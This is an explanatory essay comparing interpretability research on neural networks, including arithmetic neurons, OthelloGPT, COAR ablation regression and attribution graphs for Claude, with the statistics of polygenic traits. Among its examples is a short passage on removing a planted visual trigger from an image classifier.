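Larger models may combine rules in a similar way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other. When the model adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the sum while a parallel route works out the last digit. A review of the paper describes a feature on the last-digit route that works like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours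 answers ending in 5. If the estimate narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 would also end in 5.

Bare sums are an unusual kind of text, so the neurons might behave differently when the same problem is written in another form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as digits, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons separately for each form. The rankings agreed best for the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, while lower-ranked neurons were more often specific to one form.

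The researchers then looked at problems that a model solved in one form but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than the use of a different circuit. But many of these neurons are in layers where a probe can already read the answer, so the copying may simply have transferred a finished answer. The error could have arisen earlier, in layers or attention heads that the researchers did not examine.

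Only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms. This test is strict because a neuron can belong to several types, and the average overlap between two forms was much higher, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, a label such as "active when the result is even" seems to describe many neurons only for the form of prompt on which researchers tested them.

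### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as a weighted combination of nine terms:

*a*, and cos(2π*a* ÷ *T*) and sin(2π*a* ÷ *T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

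The first term increases steadily with the number, while the others repeat every *T* numbers. Together they form a kind of helix. The waves with period 10 encode the last digit, and the waves with period 2 encode whether the number is even. The first term and the waves with period 100 encode the number's rough size.

To check that the model uses this structure, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in the activations for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Patching in only the nine-term approximation raised it by 7.21, while patching in nine principal components, which don't assume a particular shape, raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing all the information in that layer.

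Their account of how GPT-J adds resembles the algorithm for modular addition. A small number of attention heads bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. This account also helps to explain the model's mistakes. More than 70 percent of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave were off by exactly 10. Two numbers that differ by 10 have the same values on the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the terms for rough size distinguish them.

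Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities, as the small transformer does. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may use additional methods. The helix also worked less well for some other tasks, such as integer division.

The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts overlap. A neuron whose input follows a wave of period 10 will be most active for numbers with certain last digits, so the matching algorithm could label it a digit-pattern or remainder heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves play a role but consider them only part of the mechanism. The two accounts disagree about whether one common formula generates most of the neurons' rules, as it does in modular addition. Settling this would require working out how the models get from two numbers to their sum, which neither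 study did.

### A bag of heuristics for Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves from random games, with no access to the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found that its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

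Later work showed that linear probes can read the board state from the model's activations with over 99 percent accuracy. The model seems to compute the board state first and then the legal moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) tried to explain both steps in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*.

One rule the researchers describe for working out the board concerns four neighbouring squares in a row. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule is often right, because the move may have trapped the pieces on B4 and C4, and later layers usually correct it when it is wrong. The researchers conjecture that the model works out the whole board by adding up many such local rules, but they had traced only a few.

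They had more complete evidence for legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that detected one or more patterns for a particular move almost perfectly. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 percent of all patterns, or 90.6 percent under a looser standard.

Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent on average and hardly changed the probability of other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15 percent on average, so the neurons there suppress moves that earlier layers have made more likely. Similarly, some of the variants that affect a polygenic trait raise it and others lower it.

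### What later work on Othello found

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the board and the last move, using at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rest may follow longer rules, or may only make sense in groups.

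They then ablated all the neurons that matched a given pattern, such as a particular diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with that pattern, but in only 8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific. However, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions with the matching pattern, so Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

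The model seems to have only one representation of the board. When the researchers removed the directions in the activations from which a probe read the state of a square, a newly trained linear probe did no better than chance. Many overlapping rules thus feed into a single representation. This resembles the gene programs that link many regulators to the amount of haemoglobin per cell, though neither group of researchers makes this comparison.

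*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested the idea of one neuron for one rule more strictly, by checking whether the neurons that match rules are enough to compute which pieces change colour. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons matching the rules that applied and replaced the others with their averages. The model did no better than when he averaged all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons had matched and so stayed in place. Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, but concedes that his matching was lenient and his code might contain a mistake.

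A model that uses many local rules may still be implementing an algorithm. In a comment on the 2024 post, one reader notes that even a short program for checking legal moves would run a long series of local checks, and that the program would be hard to recognise if the hardware ran them all at once. The reader suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. For legal moves it can, because all 1,036 patterns follow from a one-sentence rule of the game. The rules for working out the state of the board look less tidy. Another commenter explains that the obvious method needs up to 60 steps, one for each move, and OthelloGPT has only eight layers.

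### How many neurons carry how much of the effect?

A geneticist would want to know how concentrated the effects are. The studies give these figures:

| Network and task | Neurons | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, modular addition | 433 of 512 (85%) | Each follows one of five frequencies |
| Llama3-8B, one arithmetic operation | 3,200, or about 1.5% of those in 16 layers | Enough for high faithfulness when the other neurons in those layers are averaged |
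| GPT-J, addition | 4,587 (1%) | Enough for 80% of prompts when all other neurons are averaged |
| OthelloGPT, layer 5 | 913 of 2,048 (45%) | A short rule predicts their activity well |

The effects for arithmetic are concentrated in the larger models. One to 1.5 percent of the about 20,000 protein-coding genes would be 200 to 300 genes, so by this measure arithmetic resembles a trait that depends mainly on a few hundred genes. Under the omnigenic model, nearly every active neuron would contribute. In absolute numbers, though, 3,200 neurons is not far below the estimate of 4,000 variants for testosterone.

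The important neurons divide into something like core and peripheral genes. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 700 of the 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J accounted for 80 percent of the group's direct effect on the output. Most of the others must act mainly indirectly.

These experiments do not show that the remaining 99 percent of neurons have no effect. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average removes only the part that varies between problems, and even then GPT-J lost a fifth of its correct answers. Boyle and colleagues estimated how many variants below the significance threshold still had small effects on height, but nobody in these studies made a similar estimate for the lower-ranked neurons. The experiments on Llama3-8B also left most of the neurons in the first 15 layers unchanged, so the 1.5 percent figure applies only to the later half of the computation.

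The choice of measure can change the ranking as well. In GPT-J, averaging out some neurons raised the correct answer's average score but did not improve accuracy. The researchers mostly ablated neurons singly or in large groups, so they can't say how far the effects of individual neurons simply add up. For Othello, the 913 neurons are those whose activity is easy to describe, and we don't know how much of the model's performance depends on them.

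## Image classifiers and small language models: statistics over network parts

Geneticists can estimate how effects add up because people carry many different combinations of alleles. Interpretability researchers can create similar variation in a network by ablating random sets of its components and recording the output each time. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses this approach to build the closest counterpart of a polygenic score, mostly for image classifiers. The method is called COAR, for "component attribution via regression".

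### A polygenic score for one prediction

Shah and colleagues divided a small image classifier, a ResNet-18, into 2,306 convolutional filters, and a larger one, a ResNet-50, into 22,720. For a given image, COAR works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of filters (10 percent of them in the ResNet-18, 5 percent in the ResNet-50) and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the damaged network on the image and record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. The answer is correct if the margin is positive.
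3. Repeat this with new random sets, 50,000 times for the ResNet-18 and 100,000 times for the ResNet-50.
4. Use linear regression to fit the margin to the filters that were left:

margin ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is 1 if the filter stayed in the network and 0 if it was ablated, *w* is the filter's estimated contribution, and *b* is a constant.

The formula has the same form as a polygenic score. Each damaged copy of the network corresponds to a person, and the margin on each image corresponds to a separate trait with its own set of weights.

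COAR avoids two of the main problems of association studies. Because the researchers choose at random which filters to set to zero, there is nothing like linkage disequilibrium between neighbouring filters, and no equivalent of family background can create a false association. The weights therefore estimate causal effects, but only those of setting filters to zero. Shah and colleagues point out that this does more than remove a filter, because later layers then receive activations unlike those they normally get.

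To test the scores, the researchers ablated new random sets of filters and compared the predicted margins with the actual ones. The average correlation was 0.74 for the ResNet-18 and 0.65 for the ResNet-50. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, about 55 and 42 percent, which is similar to what the best polygenic scores explain for height.

Part of the remaining variance in height comes from the environment. A trained network has no equivalent source of variance, since the same image and the same ablated filters always give the same margin. The variance the score misses must therefore come from interactions between filters or from errors in the estimated weights. These errors are probably substantial in the ResNet-50, where 100,000 runs are only about four per estimated weight.

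Shah and colleagues also tried the simpler method of ablating one filter at a time and using the resulting change in the margin as that filter's weight. In the ResNet-50, the sum of these effects had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual margins. If the filters' effects added up, this method would have predicted the margins perfectly, so the low correlation is good evidence that a filter's effect depends on which other filters are missing. COAR does better because it measures each filter's effect across about 5,000 versions of the network, each with different filters ablated, much as a GWAS averages a variant's effect over people with different genomes.

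The scores became less accurate as conditions differed more from those used to fit them. When the researchers ablated 15 percent of the ResNet-18's filters instead of 10 percent, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

### Editing a network with the scores

Dairy breeders improve a trait by selecting on scores without knowing the mechanism, and Shah and colleagues edited networks in a similar way. To change how a network handles target images but not others, they compared each filter's average weight in the two groups of images. They divided each difference by its standard error and ablated the filters with the most extreme values.

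In one test, the researchers tried to make the ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence". Ablating eight of the 22,720 filters lowered the network's accuracy on that class from 66 to 20 percent and left its overall accuracy intact. The edit also worked on sketches of fences, although the researchers had chosen the filters using photographs.

In another test, they planted a trigger by training a ResNet-18 on images in which half of the airplanes had a small blue square, so that the network learned to associate the square with airplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89 to 37 percent. They compared ten images with and without the square and picked out 25 filters, about 1 percent of the total. Ablating these filters raised accuracy on images with the square to 84 percent and changed accuracy on normal images by no more than one percentage point.

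The method behind the first edit favours filters that matter more for fences than for other images, so it selects for what Spence and colleagues call specificity. A filter that detects edges in every picture would rank low, even though it might be more important for recognising a fence. The first edit therefore doesn't show that the network recognises fences with only eight filters.

Editing a network can have side effects, as selection for milk yield did. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47 to 85 percent but lowered overall accuracy by 5 percent.

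### Why an additive fit does not show an additive mechanism

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a network with so many non-linear steps can't really be a sum of fixed effects, and that it is surprising how accurate such a sum is. Part of the explanation for this accuracy is statistical.

Suppose an output is 1 if two parts are both present and 0 otherwise. Neither part affects the output alone, so the mechanism is not additive. Suppose also that a researcher keeps each part with probability *p*, independently of the other.

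- The output is 1 with probability *p*², so its variance is *p*²(1 − *p*²).
- A part makes a difference only when the other is present, so its average effect is *p*. It therefore contributes *p*² × *p*(1 − *p*) to the additive variance, and the two parts together contribute 2*p*³(1 − *p*).

Dividing the second result by the first gives:

additive share of the variance = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

The share is 95 percent at *p* = 0.9 and 67 percent at *p* = 0.5. The table compares the true output with the predictions of the best additive fit.

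| Parts present | True output | Frequency, *p* = 0.9 | Additive prediction, *p* = 0.9 | Frequency, *p* = 0.5 | Additive prediction, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 81% | 0.99 | 25% | 0.75 |
| One | 0 | 18% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 1% | −0.81 | 25% | −0.25 |

At *p* = 0.9, the additive prediction is badly wrong only when both parts are missing, which happens in one case out of a hundred. COAR kept 90 or 95 percent of the filters, so it would attribute at least 95 percent of the variance from such a pair to separate effects. Even if an output needed ten parts at once, separate effects would account for 59 percent of the variance at *p* = 0.9.

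If two parts are redundant, so that the output is 1 whenever at least one of them is present, the additive share at *p* = 0.9 is only 18 percent. But the output then almost never changes, and its variance is about a fifteenth of that in the first example. A study that ablates only a few parts will therefore barely show this interaction either. Other parts of a real network may also compensate for an ablated part, making that part's contribution look smaller than it is.

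The geneticists Hill, Goddard and Visscher made the same argument about genomes in 2008. At many positions, nearly everyone carries the same allele, just as most damaged copies of a network keep the same filter. Interactions between genes then appear mainly as additive variance. This may be one reason researchers found almost no epistasis for urate or IGF-1.

The example also suggests why additive weights may not carry over between settings. The best weight for each part is 0.9 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, although the mechanism is the same. Similarly, a variant's average effect can change when the frequency of an interacting variant differs between populations or shifts over generations of selection.

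### Measuring interactions directly

A ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has about 258 million pairs of filters, far too many to test separately. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead looked for interactions among 96 attention heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. Each set of 96 came from a group of three layers near the beginning, middle or end of the model.

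For each group, they chose 5,000 random sets of heads, keeping each head with a probability of 0.5, and set the output of the other heads in the group to zero. They then recorded how many of 120 multiple-choice questions about US history the model answered correctly. To these results they fitted a large number of small decision trees, each of which asks a few yes-or-no questions about which heads are present. From the trees they extracted a formula of this kind:

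accuracy = *F*₀ + Σ*F*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + Σ*F*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + terms for three or more heads

Here *s* is 1 for a head that is present and −1 for an ablated one. Because each head is present half the time, the terms are uncorrelated, and each contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance. The coefficients therefore show how much of the variance is due to single heads and how much to interactions.

The trees find combinations efficiently if important interactions among several parts usually come with important interactions among smaller groups of those parts. Butler and colleagues found this pattern for words in a model's input. The pattern may not hold for heads, and the method performs worse where it doesn't.

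Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Butler and colleagues also used the formula to choose which heads to keep, and permanently removed the rest. On 111 new questions, the resulting models were consistently more accurate than models whose heads were chosen with a purely additive fit, so at least some of the interactions were real and useful for choosing heads.

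The size of the interactions is harder to interpret. Removing half the heads in three layers is much more severe than removing 5 or 10 percent of the filters, and the two-part example shows that more severe removal alone makes interactions more visible. Accuracy also counts each answer as right or wrong, so two heads that make separate, additive contributions to the correct answer's score might appear to interact because the answer changes only when both are missing. Geneticists use the liability scale to avoid a similar problem with diseases.

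Nobody knows the true interactions in Llama, so there is nothing to check the estimates against. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using simulated genomes. The data consist of 10,000 individuals with one copy of each of 64 variants, coded as 1 or −1. Each variant has an additive effect β and may interact with one other variant:

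trait = Σβᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σβᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Of the five traits, the first had only additive genetic variance, while in the last only 12 percent of the genetic variance was additive. A network with two hidden layers learned to predict all five from the genomes, with an *R*² of at least 0.97 on individuals it had not seen. An additive score could have explained only about 12 percent of the variance in the last trait.

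The network had no constant terms, and its neurons only multiplied their totals by one number if positive and another if negative. For any one genome, its output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of the 64 inputs, but the weights can differ between genomes. Arcadia's researchers call these weights locus sensitivities. If the network has learned the true rule, they should be:

sensitivity to variant *i* = βᵢ + βᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

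Suppose a variant has an additive effect β of 0.3 and an interaction effect of 0.2. Its sensitivity is 0.5 in individuals whose interacting variant is 1 and 0.1 in those whose interacting variant is −1. If both values are equally common, the average sensitivity is 0.3, which equals the additive effect, and the variance is 0.04, the square of the interaction effect. If the interacting variant were 1 in 90 percent of individuals, the average would be 0.46, and most of the interaction would look like an additive effect.

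The average sensitivities closely matched the true additive effects in all five traits. The variances followed the interaction effects but were about 20 percent too small. The researchers could also identify which variants interacted by comparing the four possible combinations of alleles at two positions.

These were unusually favourable conditions. The main simulation had plentiful data, no linkage disequilibrium or environmental noise, and equally common alleles at every position. The method still worked when the researchers added considerable noise. However, it recovered the rules of the simulated genome, not the workings of the network, so it does not show how the 2,048 neurons represent an interaction between two variants.

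Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) also describes extending the approach to large language models. Researchers then have to interpret a separate linear model for every input instead of one non-linear network. In the simulation, averaging over these linear models worked because each pair of variants interacted the same way in every individual.

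Interactions in language models seem to be much less stable, at least between the words of a prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 openly available models. They hid different combinations of words in a multiple-choice question and calculated how much each combination contributed beyond its parts. They then made trivial changes to the surrounding text, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In the cases they show, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions changed sign, or at least doubled or halved in size, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

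Qin and colleagues regard the interactions as the patterns the model uses to reach its answer, partly because they always sum exactly to the output. But any function that depends only on which words are present can be written as such a sum, so the exact match is no evidence about how the model works. Their finding that a few percent of the interactions nearly reproduce the output is more informative. The instability could mean that the model's reasoning is fragile, or that these interactions describe it poorly.

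### Grouping heads by how they respond

Another approach is to group components that respond together, as Ota and colleagues grouped genes into programs. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, do this with a measure called susceptibility. In principle, it measures how a component would change if the training data contained slightly more of a certain kind of text. Retraining the model for every kind of text would be expensive, so the researchers estimate it from small random changes to the trained weights:

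susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall error from changing the component, error on one token − overall error)

A token here means a particular word or piece of a word in its context. After the researchers subtract each component's average, a negative value means that this token tends to become harder to predict when a change to the component harms the model overall, so the component probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the component makes the token harder to predict, perhaps by favouring a different one.

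The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each attention head. It resembles the tables biologists use to record how strongly each gene responds to each treatment. Principal component analysis then finds groups of heads whose values rise and fall together.

Baker and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3 million parameters, which has 16 attention heads in two layers and no blocks of neurons. Earlier ablation studies had shown that five of the heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the".

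The first principal component accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads and mainly separated tokens that end words from tokens that start them. The second component accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but it separated the five induction heads from the other 11. If the signs were random, they would divide the eight heads of one layer correctly only about once in 128 tries. The same separation appeared in three more copies of the model, trained from different random starting points.

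This is good evidence that shared responses can reveal a functional group, even when the group accounts for very little of the variance. However, the researchers already knew which heads to look for. The third component was partly related to matching brackets, but its heads corresponded less clearly to those identified by ablation. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the effects of ablating the same heads on the same tokens. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information, but it also means ablation can't easily confirm them.

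Wang and colleagues followed the same model through training and drew maps in which tokens with similar susceptibilities lie close together. The induction patterns gradually separated from other tokens at about the time the circuit was known to form. The maps also showed something new, a group of spaces and line breaks that moved away from the rest. Wang and colleagues call it the "spacing fin" and connect it with counting spaces. The general layout was similar in all four copies of the model.

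### Larger tests in 2026

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens and found 510 clusters, most of which seemed to have a single theme. The clusters depend on what a token does as well as on which token it is. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. The letters *h*, *u* and *y* share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

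The researchers compared the clusters with features found in a related model by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features. About half of the clusters (259) had a matching feature. Because the two methods work differently, this overlap makes it less likely that the clusters are an artefact of either one. However, the clusters group tokens rather than heads, so they show which patterns in text the model responds to similarly but not how it computes the response.

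The same groups of tokens also stayed close together in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues searched for clusters in the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models probably respond to more patterns, so the method seems to lose detail. The researchers suggest that the random changes to the weights become harder to sample well, and that distances become noisier as the number of heads grows.

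*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) gives more reason to worry about the sampling. The study tested a related measure, which estimates how tightly the model's predictions constrain a component's weights. It used the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, divided into 128 attention heads and 16 blocks of neurons. The usual sampling method moved the weights by several times their typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The method was therefore no longer measuring the immediate surroundings of the trained model.

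Ji and colleagues kept their own changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions. They first used interventions to identify 26 components that help the model close nested brackets, then compared their measure with the effects of ablation. The two rankings of all 144 components had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit.

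They also found a clear case of redundancy. Ablating all eight heads in the first layer together did far more damage than the sum of the eight separate ablations. During training, changes in the summed measure for these heads had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of ablating them singly, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating all eight together.

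## Claude models: partial circuit explanations and monitors without mechanism

Anthropic spent years trying to explain mechanistically how language models such as its own Claude work. In 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that researchers were on the right track and had a real chance of success. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort to tools that show what a model is representing, often without explaining how it arrives at an answer.

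### Dictionaries of features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The concepts interfere with each other only a little, as long as few are present at once.

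A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It learns a dictionary of features and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them:

activation = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + error

Each *d* is a feature's fixed direction in the activations, and *f* is how active that feature is on a particular token. Training reduces both the error and the number of active features, so nearly every *f* is zero on any one token. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

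Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related kind of dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input, so it can replace the block. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, so the dictionary can represent a concept carried through ten layers as one feature instead of ten. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

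### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for a single prompt as follows:

1. They replace every block of neurons with features from the dictionary, which gives them a "replacement model".
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record how far the features' output at each layer differs from that of the real neurons. They add these differences back as error terms, so that the corrected replacement produces exactly the original output.
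3. They fix the attention patterns, which determine the tokens that each attention head takes information from, as they were in the original run.
4. They calculate how much each active feature, error term and input token contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. They prune the graph by removing the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output.
6. They group features with related meanings by hand.
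7. They suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With the attention patterns fixed, the fourth step is simple, because the input to a feature *t* is a sum over everything that feeds into it:

input to *t* = Σ*a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activity of an earlier feature *s*, and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to *t*. The formula looks like a polygenic score, but the researchers built its additivity into the replacement model rather than discovering it in Claude. The formula also holds for only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts and found most of them hard to understand. One reason is that a connection can have a large weight but no effect, because the two features are never active together.

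### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state and then its capital. The graph contained the following chain:

- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
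- The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model continued with words that were not capitals. They then found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce the capital of California.

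Another graph showed that Claude plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the dictionary lacks the right features.

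Almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues investigated involved several routes, some cooperating and some competing. The graphs also often contained late features that lower the probability of the word the model is about to output, including one that suppresses "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence. Neurons in the last layer of OthelloGPT similarly suppress moves that earlier layers promote.

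### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and they say that even in these cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the explanation is missing because of pruning, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the amount of behaviour explained by 20 percent. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off between graph size and completeness for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

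| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 58% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 236 | 87% |

The first 27 nodes account for 58 percentage points, and the next 209 add only 29. GWAS of height show similar diminishing returns. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model that reproduces its output. They found a similar concentration in a variety of language models, where a small set of nodes, mostly in early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

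The error terms are another gap, because researchers can't interpret them. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, which is roughly the share of the neuron blocks' output that the features failed to reproduce. Even smaller errors can matter a great deal, because they compound from layer to layer. In a small 18-layer model, the reconstruction error was only 11.5 percent, but without the correction for errors, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The test did exclude tokens that were very easy to predict.

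Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also leave out why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which was presumably because it had followed "Aunt" before. With multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model picked the option it had marked as correct, but not how it recognised the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

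Their experiments support the graphs at a coarse level. When they ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. But the same change had increasingly different effects in the replacement model and the original model as it passed through more layers. The researchers also usually tested whole groups of features, and tried several ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. A successful test therefore shows that a group of features matters in roughly the expected way, but it is much weaker evidence about the individual connections.

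### Is the remainder like missing heritability?

Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the computation that their dictionaries fail to capture "dark matter". As with missing heritability, researchers can measure the gap without knowing what fills it. Geneticists recovered most of the missing heritability by measuring more people and more variants. The closest equivalent for a language model is a larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries reduced reconstruction error, though with diminishing returns, and Ameisen and colleagues think even their largest ones were too small to include every concept the model might represent.

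Larger dictionaries also had more specific features, which caused a problem with no parallel in genetics, since a larger GWAS doesn't split a variant into several narrower ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word occurs. Although larger dictionaries fit the activations better, they did not give a better account of the mechanism. The replacement model's responses to interventions matched the original model's no more closely than before, and if anything slightly less.

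*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used linear regression to predict a sparse autoencoder's error from the original activation. This split the error into a linear part that the regression could predict and a non-linear remainder. If the autoencoder has missed some features, and these are directions like the ones it has learned, their contribution to the error should be roughly a linear function of the activation. The linear part therefore gives an idea of how much undiscovered features could explain. Geneticists similarly estimated the total contribution of common variants before they had identified most of them.

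The size of the non-linear part was harder to predict from the activations than the size of the linear part, which suggests that it contains fewer features still to be learned. New autoencoders trained on the non-linear part also reconstructed their input less accurately than those trained on the linear part, and their features were harder to interpret. So part of the remainder may well be ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find, but another part seems to be something this kind of dictionary represents poorly. That part could include errors the autoencoder introduces, for example by misestimating how active a feature is. These training experiments used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for one layer of Google's Gemma model, so the proportions may be different in Claude.

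A larger dictionary wouldn't fix some of the graphs' omissions. A dictionary that replaces only neuron blocks can't explain attention patterns. The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can be just as important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which seem to be active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model made up an answer about someone requires knowing why those features were inactive. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person named Michael Batkin.

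The dictionaries may also be the wrong tool. Nick Cammarata, in *Neurons Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. He attributes the confusing neurons in a classic image classifier to flaws in its architecture and to weak interpretability tools. He found that, after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models also have short descriptions and predictable activity.

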